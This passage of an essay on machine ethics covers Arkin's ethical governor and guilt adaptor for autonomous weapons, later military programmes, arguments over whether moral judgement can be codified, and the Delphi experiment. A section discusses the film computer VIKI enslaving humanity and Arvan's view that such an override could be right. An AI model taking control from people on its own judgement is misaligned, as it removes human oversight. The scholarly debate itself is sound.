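| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
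| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

### A funeral and a taxi

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs followed a set flight path and looked for enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, each with a military necessity value of 2. It was allowed to attack them only inside two marked kill zones. The researchers set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

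In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they based it loosely on a real event. The control software orders an attack. The governor has four relevant facts about the target: the perception system has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, it is in the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The program counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.

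Most people who thought the drone should hold its fire would give as their reason that the soldiers were burying their dead. The governor has no representation of mourning. Its rule about landmarks protects the mourners only because people usually bury their dead in cemeteries. The rule would not have protected them if they had held the funeral in an open field, and it would still have protected them if they had been firing mortars from among the graves.

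In the second scenario the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the mission's obligations include "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore starts the proportionality routine with the 500-pound bomb. The routine rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that, or the apartment building, because that would be too much damage for this target. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. That counts as low damage, which the table permits at level 2, so the attack goes ahead.

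If somebody had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the table would have forbidden the same attack. The person who chose the rating therefore decided what could happen to the people in the taxi, probably without knowing that there would be a taxi. The order of the search also matters, because the routine stops once the bomb passes and doesn't compare it with a Hellfire missile. The missile, with its radius of 20 feet, might have spared the people in the taxi, though it would probably have missed the convoy.

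### What people decided beforehand

The demonstrations show that the program applies its rules as intended, but not that a real robot could obey the laws of war, because the simulation supplied the facts that are hardest to obtain on a battlefield. Arkin and colleagues concede that in most situations current technology cannot tell legitimate targets from others accurately enough. They expect machines to do this better than people eventually, because of faster processing, more kinds of sensors and data from many vantage points.

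In Weng's interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin says he never intended the system for use in the field, and he never tried to encode all the laws of war. He recommends such robots only for narrow tasks in high-intensity combat between states, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and thinks they are unsuited to counter-insurgency. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis explain that insurgencies are difficult for the design because guerrillas deliberately look like civilians. Even a program with a clear definition of "combatant" may be unable to tell who is one.

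Even with perfect sensors, people would have to make several moral decisions before the robot set out, including where to set the certainty threshold. If it is 0.9 and the robot's estimates are accurate, one in ten of the targets that only just reach it will not be combatants. A higher threshold would protect more civilians but let more enemy soldiers escape, who might then kill someone else. Engineers can measure how often each kind of mistake happens at each setting, but how many civilian deaths to accept to prevent one soldier's escape is a moral judgment.

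The other settings also call for judgement. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns the military necessity of a target. Somebody has to decide how many deaths count as "low" damage, which buildings count as cultural landmarks, where the kill zones are and which enemies the robot is obliged to attack. Once these decisions are in the database, the governor only has to compare numbers and check logical conditions. It deals with moral matters, since it distinguishes hospitals from tanks and counts expected casualties, but people have already decided how much weight to give each of these things.

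### The governor at Huesca

Suppose a robot with an ethical governor is in Orwell's ditch when the man runs along the parapet holding up his trousers. Its commander has authorised it to snipe at the enemy trench and accepted responsibility. The perception system detects a man jumping out of the trench and classifies him as a combatant. If it has learned to rely on uniforms, his being half-dressed may lower its certainty that he is a soldier below the threshold for firing, and the robot will hold its fire. Orwell, however, held his fire even though he had no doubt that the man was a soldier.

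Suppose instead that the certainty is high enough. No prohibition applies, because the man has not surrendered and isn't wounded, and no hospital or landmark is nearby. If the rules of engagement require the robot to shoot at enemy soldiers who leave the trench, the governor goes on to the proportionality routine. A single bullet with no civilians nearby causes no collateral damage, so the table permits the shot even at level 1, and the robot fires.

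If there is no such obligation, the robot holds its fire and the man lives. It would also have spared him if he had been fully dressed and carrying a machine gun, so an observer who took this for mercy would be mistaken. In none of these cases does the robot treat the state of his clothes as a reason to spare him.

A programmer could add a prohibition on shooting at men who are holding up their trousers. The robot would then hold its fire, as Orwell did, but the programmer would have been the one who saw why the trousers mattered. A separate problem is whether anyone could write enough such rules in advance.

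Orwell could choose whether to shoot because his rules permitted the shot without requiring it. The governor cannot make that kind of choice. It allows a lethal action only if a rule requires it and nothing forbids it, and when both conditions are met it has no other basis for withholding fire. The proportionality routine selects among weapons and positions and takes account of expected deaths, which matter morally, but its instructions determine which option it must take, so it does not exercise discretion either.

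Arkin's design forbids lethal force in any situation the governor's rules don't cover. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis reply that the robot must first recognise that its rules don't apply, which can be as hard as applying them. Still, the default is cautious. Moral discretion is needed when rules don't cover a situation, and Arkin's robot is designed to hold fire then instead of trying to work out what is right.

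The governor can therefore veto attacks but has no moral discretion. In Moor's terms it is an explicit ethical agent, though a limited one, because it cannot question its own rules. Another component, the responsibility advisor, tells the operator why the robot will not fire. Communications of the ACM describes two overrides. One stops an attack, like a big red button, and the other lets an attack go ahead against the governor's decision. The second requires two people's approval and sends a message to military lawyers, which Arkin hopes will discourage illegal attacks.

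Arkin also writes of a robot's right to refuse an unethical order. The robot would refuse because a rule in its database forbade the action, though the word "right" suggests a soldier with a conscience. Its refusal could still save lives. A robot that reliably refused to shoot prisoners would be better in that respect than a soldier who used his discretion to shoot them.

### Artificial guilt

The governor checks an attack before it happens, and Arkin's ethical adaptor, the component modelled on human guilt, responds afterwards. The adaptor keeps a number that can only rise during a mission, unless an operator intervenes. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, the robot may not use any weapon until people have reviewed what happened, though it can still do reconnaissance.

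After an attack, the robot compares the actual damage with what the governor predicted. If the damage was significantly worse, the adaptor adds

guilt = *a* × (*w*₁*f* + *w*₂*c* + *w*₃*x* + *w*₄*s* + *h* − θ).

Here *f* is the number of friendly casualties and *c* is the number of non-combatant casualties. *x* measures how far non-combatant casualties exceeded what the target's importance allowed, and *s* measures the same for damage to civilian buildings. *h* represents criticism from human operators, and θ is a threshold set for each robot. The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same damage produces less guilt when military necessity is higher.

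Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily, to illustrate the idea. A friendly casualty has infinite weight and immediately brings the robot to the maximum. A non-combatant casualty has a weight of 1, each unit of excess casualties 50 and each unit of excess structural damage 25. In their example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two non-combatants and badly damages a building, which the adaptor treats as an underestimate of one unit on each count. There are no friendly casualties, and the calculation leaves out *h* and θ, so

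guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles, again kills more civilians than predicted, and reaches the maximum of 100. All its weapons then shut down.

The two deaths account for only 2 of the 77 points in the brackets, and errors in prediction for the other 75. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths, its own assessment would have added no guilt, because the adaptor compares the outcome with the forecast before adding any. Likewise, if the bomb killed exactly as many people in the taxi as the governor expected, the robot's guilt would not rise unless a human criticised it, whereas a pilot who had knowingly dropped that bomb might feel guilty about them for years.

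This number might be better called a measure of unreliability. It makes sense to take bombs away from a machine that keeps underestimating their effects, just as a bank blocks a card after several wrong PINs. Arkin told Weng that his team had deliberately excluded learning in the field because they feared the robot would start to generalise about whom it could attack. The adaptor can only make the robot less dangerous. The team also planned a review after the mission that could lead to new prohibitions, but had not built it.

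The design has no component for compassion, partly because the team found few models of it. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion anyway, because the laws already protect civilians and the wounded. The argument has some merit, since much of the law exists because people felt compassion for the victims of earlier wars. But the man at Huesca was neither a civilian nor wounded, so Orwell showed him compassion that the laws of war did not require.

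### Later military programmes

Arkin's project ended around 2010, but the United States military has continued to fund other work on the ethics of autonomous machines. Arkin later modified the governor and the adaptor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers get along.

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research began funding a project on moral competence in robots, led by Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University with researchers at Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They wanted to work out what human moral competence consists of and then model it in a machine. In one of their examples, a robot medic taking urgently needed medicine to a field hospital comes across a marine with a broken leg and has to decide whether to stop. Its orders don't settle this, so it has to use discretion in a way that the governor's two scenarios don't require.

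Most of the later work keeps moral decisions with people. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* concerns unmanned vessels that operate far from their commander for long periods and must still follow the commander's intent. The project aims to show that nothing in the technology prevents robots from working under the same kind of ethical constraints as people, while commanders retain moral and legal authority. Cadets at the West Point military academy have helped develop training software that gives an ethical score to commanders' decisions about using autonomous weapons. In DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), one cadet says the aim is for commanders to be "moral agents when using these things".

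*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes giving the machine more to decide. Before deciding whether to fire, an autonomous weapon would simulate many versions of a situation and work out how much weight to give to protecting its own side and how much to proportionality. People choose the settings for Arkin's governor, but here they would choose the method for calculating the weights, not the weights themselves. Like Arkin's prototype, the proposal assumes that the weapon can already recognise its targets reliably.

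In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, invited bids for its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV is meant to produce benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. The programme does not build weapons or write the software that controls them. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Kitware (2024), a software company, received $3.9 million. Another contractor, CoVar, plans to represent ethical scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts. Its chief technology officer speaks of "a new mathematics of ethics" in an announcement by CoVar's partner Duality.

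The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, is more cautious, saying in DARPA's announcement, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One difficulty is that a benchmark needs a standard of correct behaviour. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. Judged only by that standard, Orwell would have done badly at Huesca, because his commander presumably did not intend him to spare people.

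According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, ASIMOV was planned as a two-phase programme lasting 24 months, which would take it to about the end of 2026. DARPA's page on the programme lists no results. The most recent related publication is *REBAR* ("Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness"), which appeared in May 2026. It has the same aim as ASIMOV, but its funding acknowledgement names only DARPA, not the programme.

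## Whether moral judgement can be written down as rules

Programmers could keep adding prohibitions to Arkin's governor, like the one against shooting men who are holding up their trousers, but it isn't obvious that the list would ever be complete.

Moral judgement is codifiable if someone can state it in a finite set of rules that give the right answer in every case and that a person without moral judgement could apply. Many rules meet only part of this definition. "Do the right thing" is short and never wrong, but only someone who can already tell right from wrong can apply it. "Never kill anyone" is easier to apply, but most people think it gives the wrong answer when killing is the only way to stop a murderer. A list of every possible situation with the correct verdict beside it would always be right and require no judgement to use, but nobody could finish writing it.

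The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use codifiability to argue against autonomous weapons. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A programmed machine can only apply rules.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgement.
3. So a programmed machine cannot judge morally.

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor target recognition. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold for every future machine. They admit that their premises could be false, but if the premises are true, better technology will not help. They concentrate on showing that moral judgement cannot be written down as rules. They say little in defence of the claim that machines can only apply rules, which they seem to find obvious.

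### Why morality may not be a code

The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He writes that however subtle the code, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". In McDowell's view, a person recognises such a case by seeing what the situation requires, not by consulting a better code. This ability is close to what Aristotle called practical wisdom.

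*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on McDowell's paper, presents a further argument about hard cases. If judging a case always meant deducing the answer from principles, people who could not resolve a conflict of duties would just not be clever enough, and the case would not really be hard. So if some cases really are hard, moral judgement may not be deduction. This argument is weaker, because some chess positions are extremely hard even though the rules of chess settle who can win them.

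Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He is a particularist, which means he thinks moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. The same fact can count in favour of an action in one situation, and count against it or be irrelevant in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to her, but it may be no reason if you then find out that she stole it from a library.

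An opponent could reply that the principle only needs rewording as "people should return what they borrow to its rightful owner." Margaret Little, another particularist, answers that nobody can spell out in finite form all the context on which a fact's moral meaning depends. She also observes that good and bad people can agree that cruelty is bad but differ in how they see a situation, and teaching a cruel person one more principle may not change how that person sees it.

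Purves and colleagues also argue that even moral theories built on principles need judgement to apply them. Kant told people to act only on policies that they could want everyone to follow. A soldier at Huesca could describe his policy as "I shoot enemy soldiers in wartime" or as "I shoot defenceless men", and he needs judgement to decide which description to test. Rule-consequentialists hold that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. One of them, Brad Hooker, admits that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination as well as attention to detail. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others. When these duties conflict, he advises studying the situation until one forms a considered opinion about which matters more.

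Act-utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, is harder to fit into this pattern. A utilitarian can say that predicting happiness takes knowledge of the facts but no moral judgement. But on a simple reading, the theory requires a doctor to kill one patient if that would save five others. McDowell could cite this as a case where applying the rule mechanically strikes us as wrong. Some utilitarians would answer that the rule is right and our reaction is mistaken. Whether morality can be written down as rules therefore depends partly on whether we should trust the principle or our reaction when they conflict.

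### A rule for Huesca

Suppose a programmer wants a rule that would make a robot spare the man with the trousers, as Orwell did. Each attempt below corrects the one before it.

| Proposed rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Do not shoot an enemy who is holding up his trousers. | It allows the robot to shoot a man in the bath, who is just as defenceless. |
| Do not shoot an enemy who poses no immediate threat. | It protects an unarmed officer who is planning tomorrow's massacre of a village. |
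| Do not shoot an enemy who poses no immediate threat, unless he is carrying out a military task. | The man at Huesca was presumably taking a message to an officer, so the robot may now shoot him. |
| Do not shoot an enemy who poses no immediate threat, unless his task is important enough to justify killing him. | Only someone with moral judgement can apply it. |

The last rule is hard to fault because "important enough" leaves the decision to whoever applies it. A programmer could replace the phrase with a number, as Arkin's team did with its five levels of military necessity, but someone would still have to choose the number for each task.

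Schieman ran into the same difficulty with a rule for his young son. "Don't hit people" seems to forbid self-defence. Allowing the boy to hit only someone who is hurting him is better, but it does not address questions such as whether he may hit first to prevent an attack. Telling him to hit only when strictly necessary covers every case, but leaves him to work out what is necessary.

A rule can also create its own counterexamples. If the enemy learned that robots spare men who are holding up their trousers, its messengers would hold up their trousers to avoid being shot.

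These attempts show that the person amending the rule knows something the rule doesn't yet contain, because he recognises each counterexample without its help. They do not show that no final rule exists, since four failures are weak evidence that a much later attempt would also fail. To prove that morality is uncodifiable, McDowell would need a method for finding a counterexample to any rule anyone could propose, but he only predicts that counterexamples will keep turning up. The prediction still matters in practice, because a robot needs the right rule before it gets to the trench, while Orwell could discover the exception when he saw it.

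It is also unclear whether a moral code has to settle this case. Walzer noticed that Orwell did not say he shouldn't shoot. If shooting and not shooting were both morally permissible, a code that permits both is correct as it stands. A robot that followed the code would still need some way to choose, and if it chose by tossing a coin, a decision not to shoot would not be an act of mercy.

### Know-how and relevance

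A machine might have moral judgement even if nobody can write that judgement down. To rule this out, Purves and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence who disputed the assumption that formal rules can reproduce complex human behaviour. He argued that a computer has to rely on a list of separate instructions, which could never contain all the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how.

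Cycling also shows a weakness in the argument. Physicists can write equations for a moving bicycle, and a robot can use them to keep its balance, although cyclists do not. A program may therefore reproduce a skill even when the people who have it cannot state any rules for it. Similarly, chess masters often recognise a good move at a glance, and programs that work differently beat them. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for moral judgement than for chess, because a moral decision can depend on almost anything a person knows about the world and not only on the position on a board.

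Finding the relevant facts is one form of the *frame problem*. The problem originally concerned how a program that reasons by logic could represent everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of things to ignore.

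A programmer listing relevant facts in advance would probably have left out both the man's trousers, which mattered at Huesca, and the colour of his hair, which did not. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) raises a similar difficulty for rules against harm. Even with a good definition of harm, a machine would have to understand enough about the world to recognise the wider effects of its actions. The difficulty grows with the range of things the machine can do. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes a machine that would be morally perfect because it only repeats a loop of intrinsically good actions, but the idea works only for something as simple as a toaster.

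A household robot faces the frame problem even when it makes tea, so the problem is not specific to ethics. People somehow pick out what matters, and the frame problem gives no reason to think only a living brain could.

### What it takes to follow the laws of war

Arkin regards the laws of war as clear, but Schieman, who teaches at West Point, finds three difficulties in them.

Rules are of very different kinds. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" is so specific that nobody could understand it without knowing how to apply it. "Treat people with respect" is so general that it covers countless situations. Laws range from very specific to very general, and some forbid or require things while others only permit them.

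Rules can also contain words that are open to interpretation. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. Depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read, this could restrict attacks severely or hardly at all. Schieman cites research suggesting that the everyday meaning of the word depends on social norms, which vary between communities.

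Third, soldiers can seldom apply a law by itself. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, but a reader could not work that out from the sentence alone. Laws can also conflict with local orders. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seem to be helping the wounded, because the enemy also uses such vehicles to recover weapons. The attack may be legal, but it conflicts with the purpose of protecting medical vehicles.

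Human soldiers face all of this too, and most follow the law. Schieman concludes that a law-abiding machine would be very hard to build, but he does not call it impossible. He has some sympathy for the objection that a weapon only needs to comply with the law, whether or not it follows any explicit rule. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to the ban on attacking civilians but with unintended exceptions, and that nobody could be sure it hadn't.

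### Rigid and flexible principles

*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in arguing that more precise rules cannot remove the need for interpretation. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding two. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004 and 1008, thinking he is going on in the same way. Any further explanation is another instruction he could misread.

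A computer carries out its instructions without interpreting them, so it does not have the pupil's problem. But programmers still have to either fix what a word like "harm" means or leave the machine some freedom to decide. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that both choices cause problems.

If programmers turned Kant's principle of respect for humanity into a strict ban on using physical force against anyone who is not hurting somebody else, the machine could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. Arvan doubts that adding exceptions would help, because people do not agree on what they are. He also discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower.

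The same film shows what can go wrong with a flexible principle. Its central computer, VIKI, decides that protecting people from harm means enslaving them. Programmers could rule out that interpretation, but Arvan thinks temporarily enslaving humanity would be right if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. A machine that could never consider that option would again be too rigid.

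Programmers could instead let the machine learn from human behaviour how to interpret principles, but Arvan expects it to learn people's moral failures as well and magnify them. He calls the choice among these options a trilemma, but he thinks machines could still make moral judgements. In his view, people cope by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with each other over what their principles mean, and machines could do the same more reliably.

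Arvan's case against rigid rules rests largely on the fact that people disagree about issues such as torture and abortion. A correct set of exceptions to the rules might still exist. Programmers would not know which set to use, but a doctor or soldier who has to act on a disputed principle has the same problem.

### The halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) looks to mathematics for a limit on moral machines. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. If there were such a checker, *H*, one could write a program *D* that takes the code of any program *p* and uses *H* to predict whether *p* would finish if given its own code as input. *D* then runs for ever if *H* predicts that *p* would finish, and stops if *H* predicts that *p* would run for ever. When *D* is given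 its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *D*. Turing's proof therefore gives a counterexample to every possible checker, whereas McDowell has no equivalent proof for moral codes.

Passamonti applies Turing's theorem to a drone that has learned its moral principles from data. The drone is flying to bomb aircraft at an enemy base when civilians gather near the target, presumably as human shields. It has to reconsider the strike given its commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. If its calculation never ends, it will carry on and bomb the base without having decided to. Passamonti argues that, by Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee that this will not happen. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all circumstances.

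Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program always finishes. One pass through an ordinary neural network, for example, always finishes because it takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps. Passamonti limits his conclusion to machines that learn their principles and leaves open whether it extends to machines whose principles are coded in. Turing's proof gives no reason to treat the two differently, since it applies to programs regardless of how they are made.

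The theorem also has little bearing on decisions with a deadline. Running a program for ten seconds shows whether it finishes within ten seconds. Engineers can add a timer that ends the calculation and choose what happens next. Passamonti's drone bombs the base because carrying on is its default, whereas Arkin's robot holds its fire by default. Passamonti says that a moral agent must decide within the time available. The real difficulty is therefore speed, since a machine may be able to solve a problem in principle but need longer than it has. Stenseke's work on how much computation moral problems require is more relevant to this difficulty than the halting problem is.

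Passamonti's standard would exclude people as well. He says a human operator would always make a new decision, even if it was only to continue, but people sometimes freeze. Nobody can guarantee that a particular pilot will reach a decision in every possible situation. If a computer can simulate a human brain, Turing's theorem applies to the simulation as much as to the drone. If it can't, the reason it can't is what separates people from machines, and Passamonti would have to argue for that separately.

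Proving that a machine always reaches the right decision would be harder than proving that it always reaches a decision at all, because the first proof would need a formal definition of acting morally. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) offers a definition of a moral machine but warns that it may not be the right one for a universal machine ethics.

### Rules that are good enough

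Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, argue against particularists that people learn what "cruel" means from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. They must therefore have picked up some pattern, and a description of that pattern, however long, would be a principle. A particularist can reply that the pattern may be visible only to people who already care about suffering, in which case nobody could describe it in terms that someone without moral judgement could use. Other generalists say that principles state what counts for or against an action. On this view, a promise always counts for something, even when other considerations outweigh it. A list of such principles could be complete, but somebody would still have to weigh them against each other, as in Ross's theory.

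In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) defends rule-governed machines on different grounds, arguing that they can produce good enough law because "good enough is all that law ever is". In one of his examples, a human interviewer rates an offender's remorse from one to ten, and a machine gives lighter sentences for more remorse. MacIntosh suggests that people might accept even this crude-sounding method, because law and morality leave a lot of latitude. When the parties dispute a law's meaning, the machine could pick one of their interpretations at random and search earlier cases for an argument to support it. If it found none, it could try another interpretation. People who did not know how the machine had reached its verdict might find the verdict perfectly plausible.

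MacIntosh also thinks critics ask too much of a single machine. Legislators, judges and police officers each do part of the work of the law without having to master all of morality, and he argues that a robot would likewise need only the rules for its own job. Another objection is that robots can follow rules but not discover them. He replies that there are rules for making rules, such as those in a constitution, and that programmers could give these to a machine too.

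The sentencing machine leaves the hardest question, how sorry the offender really is, to the interviewer. Choosing interpretations at random could also send one of two identical offenders to prison and free the other. Human judges are inconsistent too, but people regard this as a fault to correct. Even so, MacIntosh gives good reason to think that rules can be useful without being complete.

He does not claim that judgement is only a matter of following rules. He writes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that other laws already cover every such case. A robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand the law, which is close to saying that it would lack moral discretion.

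*Should we stop killer robots* uses invented figures to make a similar case for machines without moral judgement. A soldier with sound judgement who is slow and misreads the scene picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier only because he judges morally. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, but argue separately that a machine would not act for the right reasons.

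A more basic problem with their argument from codifiability is that "rule" means a program instruction in the premise about machines but a moral principle in the premise about judgement. Both premises can be true even if a machine can judge morally, because its instructions might produce good judgements without containing any moral principles.

To repair the argument, Purves and colleagues would have to show that no instructions of any kind could produce the judgements of a wise person. This is a much stronger claim than McDowell's, and examples like the one from Huesca do not support it. If a computer could simulate a wise person's brain in enough detail, the simulation would be a set of such instructions. *Should we stop killer robots* mentions brain emulation as one way around the argument. Another is machine learning, where the programmer supplies a method for generalising from examples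 rather than a list of moral principles. Even Dancy, who rejects moral principles more completely than McDowell does, thinks this might work.

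## Whether moral judgement can be learned from examples

A program that learns from examples can give moral verdicts even though nobody has put moral rules into it. To build one that labels short descriptions of actions as right or wrong, engineers start with a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. The program turns a description into numbers, runs them through the network and gets a probability for each verdict. It then works out how a small change in each weight would make the verdict a person gave more probable, and makes those changes. After many examples, the network can give verdicts on descriptions nobody has labelled.

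If *s*ₙ is the *n*th description and *j*ₙ is the verdict a person gave on it, training looks for weights that make

−Σ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

as small as possible. The sum is large when the network gives low probabilities to the verdicts people actually gave. It would be zero if the network gave each of those verdicts a probability of 1.

Purves and colleagues assume that a programmed machine can only apply rules. If "rules" means moral rules, a trained network is a counterexample. Its instructions are all arithmetic, so it could judge well even if morality cannot be codified. A critic might answer that training writes a moral code into the weights in a form nobody can read. But if such a code always gave the right answer, a person with no moral judgement could apply it by doing the arithmetic, so morality would be codifiable. The critic would do better to deny that training produces good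 judgement, a claim people can test.

### Howard's moral learners

Don Howard accepts the objection to Arkin's governor that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he proposes supplementing the rules with a network that learns. He draws on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle in which people become honest or brave by practising until the right response is a habit. Howard thinks a machine could acquire habits of moral response from experience, much as well-raised children do.

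Arkin objects that learning puts the robot's competence in a "black box". The robot could not justify its choices, though he thinks a moral machine should at least be able to do that, and its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are also unpredictable and make up their justifications afterwards. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and adds that researchers are making progress in extracting explanations from trained networks.

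His reply is more convincing about justification than about prediction. Armies know from long experience what mistakes frightened or angry soldiers make, and they train and supervise soldiers accordingly. A network may make mistakes that no soldier would, and every copy of it will make the same ones.

Other critics point out that people do not agree on which morality a machine should learn. Howard values moral diversity among robots as he does among people. For example, a health-care robot in Saudi Arabia might rightly differ from one in Europe in its habits about touching patients and seeing them unveiled. For weapons, he thinks the widely accepted laws of war provide enough agreement.

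Children, however, learn from more than other people's verdicts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton explains that children develop morally as they come to understand causes, other minds and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A network that learns from descriptions and verdicts gets only part of what children learn from.

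### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes an attempt by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington to find out how much a machine could learn about morality from verdicts alone. They trained a network called Delphi on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from an advice column and from internet forums where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, supplied the judgements. The researchers started with a language model that already had some common sense, because seeing what is wrong with asking a child to poke a socket with a coin requires knowing that sockets are dangerous.

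Delphi classed "killing a bear" as "it's wrong", killing a bear to save a child as "it's okay", and killing one to please a child as "it's wrong". A written code would have needed an exception for saving children and a limit on that exception, both of which Delphi learned from examples.

Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of the examples the team had kept out of training. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time, scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent when its instructions included thirty examples. Delphi had the advantage of having trained on the same kind of question from the same sources. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent when it had to classify actions as good, bad or up to the individual. The team also wrote 259 situations in which added context could change the verdict. Delphi got 88.7 per cent of them right, compared with 72.6 per cent for GPT-3 with thirty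 examples.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9 per cent accuracy. This suggests that the original language model already contained much of what Delphi needed.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers out of it, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Delphi's verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was "it's okay", though $15 billion was "wasteful". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

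Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of about 8,000 statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. It rejected 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Some of the errors may therefore have come from reading statements about rights as descriptions of how the world treats people.

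Delphi could also fail on odd questions that almost anyone would get right, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. "Killing a bear to save a child" and "committing genocide to create jobs" both describe a bad act with a good purpose. A network that had only learned to approve of such descriptions when the purpose sounded good enough would get the bear right and the genocide wrong, and its accuracy on ordinary examples would not reveal the problem.

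### Opinion and ethics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the data as well as the aim. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a religious rule. The data also leave out the context of situations. People choose differently when they read about a dilemma than when they act in a virtual-reality version of it, so judgements of a written description may be a poor guide to judgements of the event itself.

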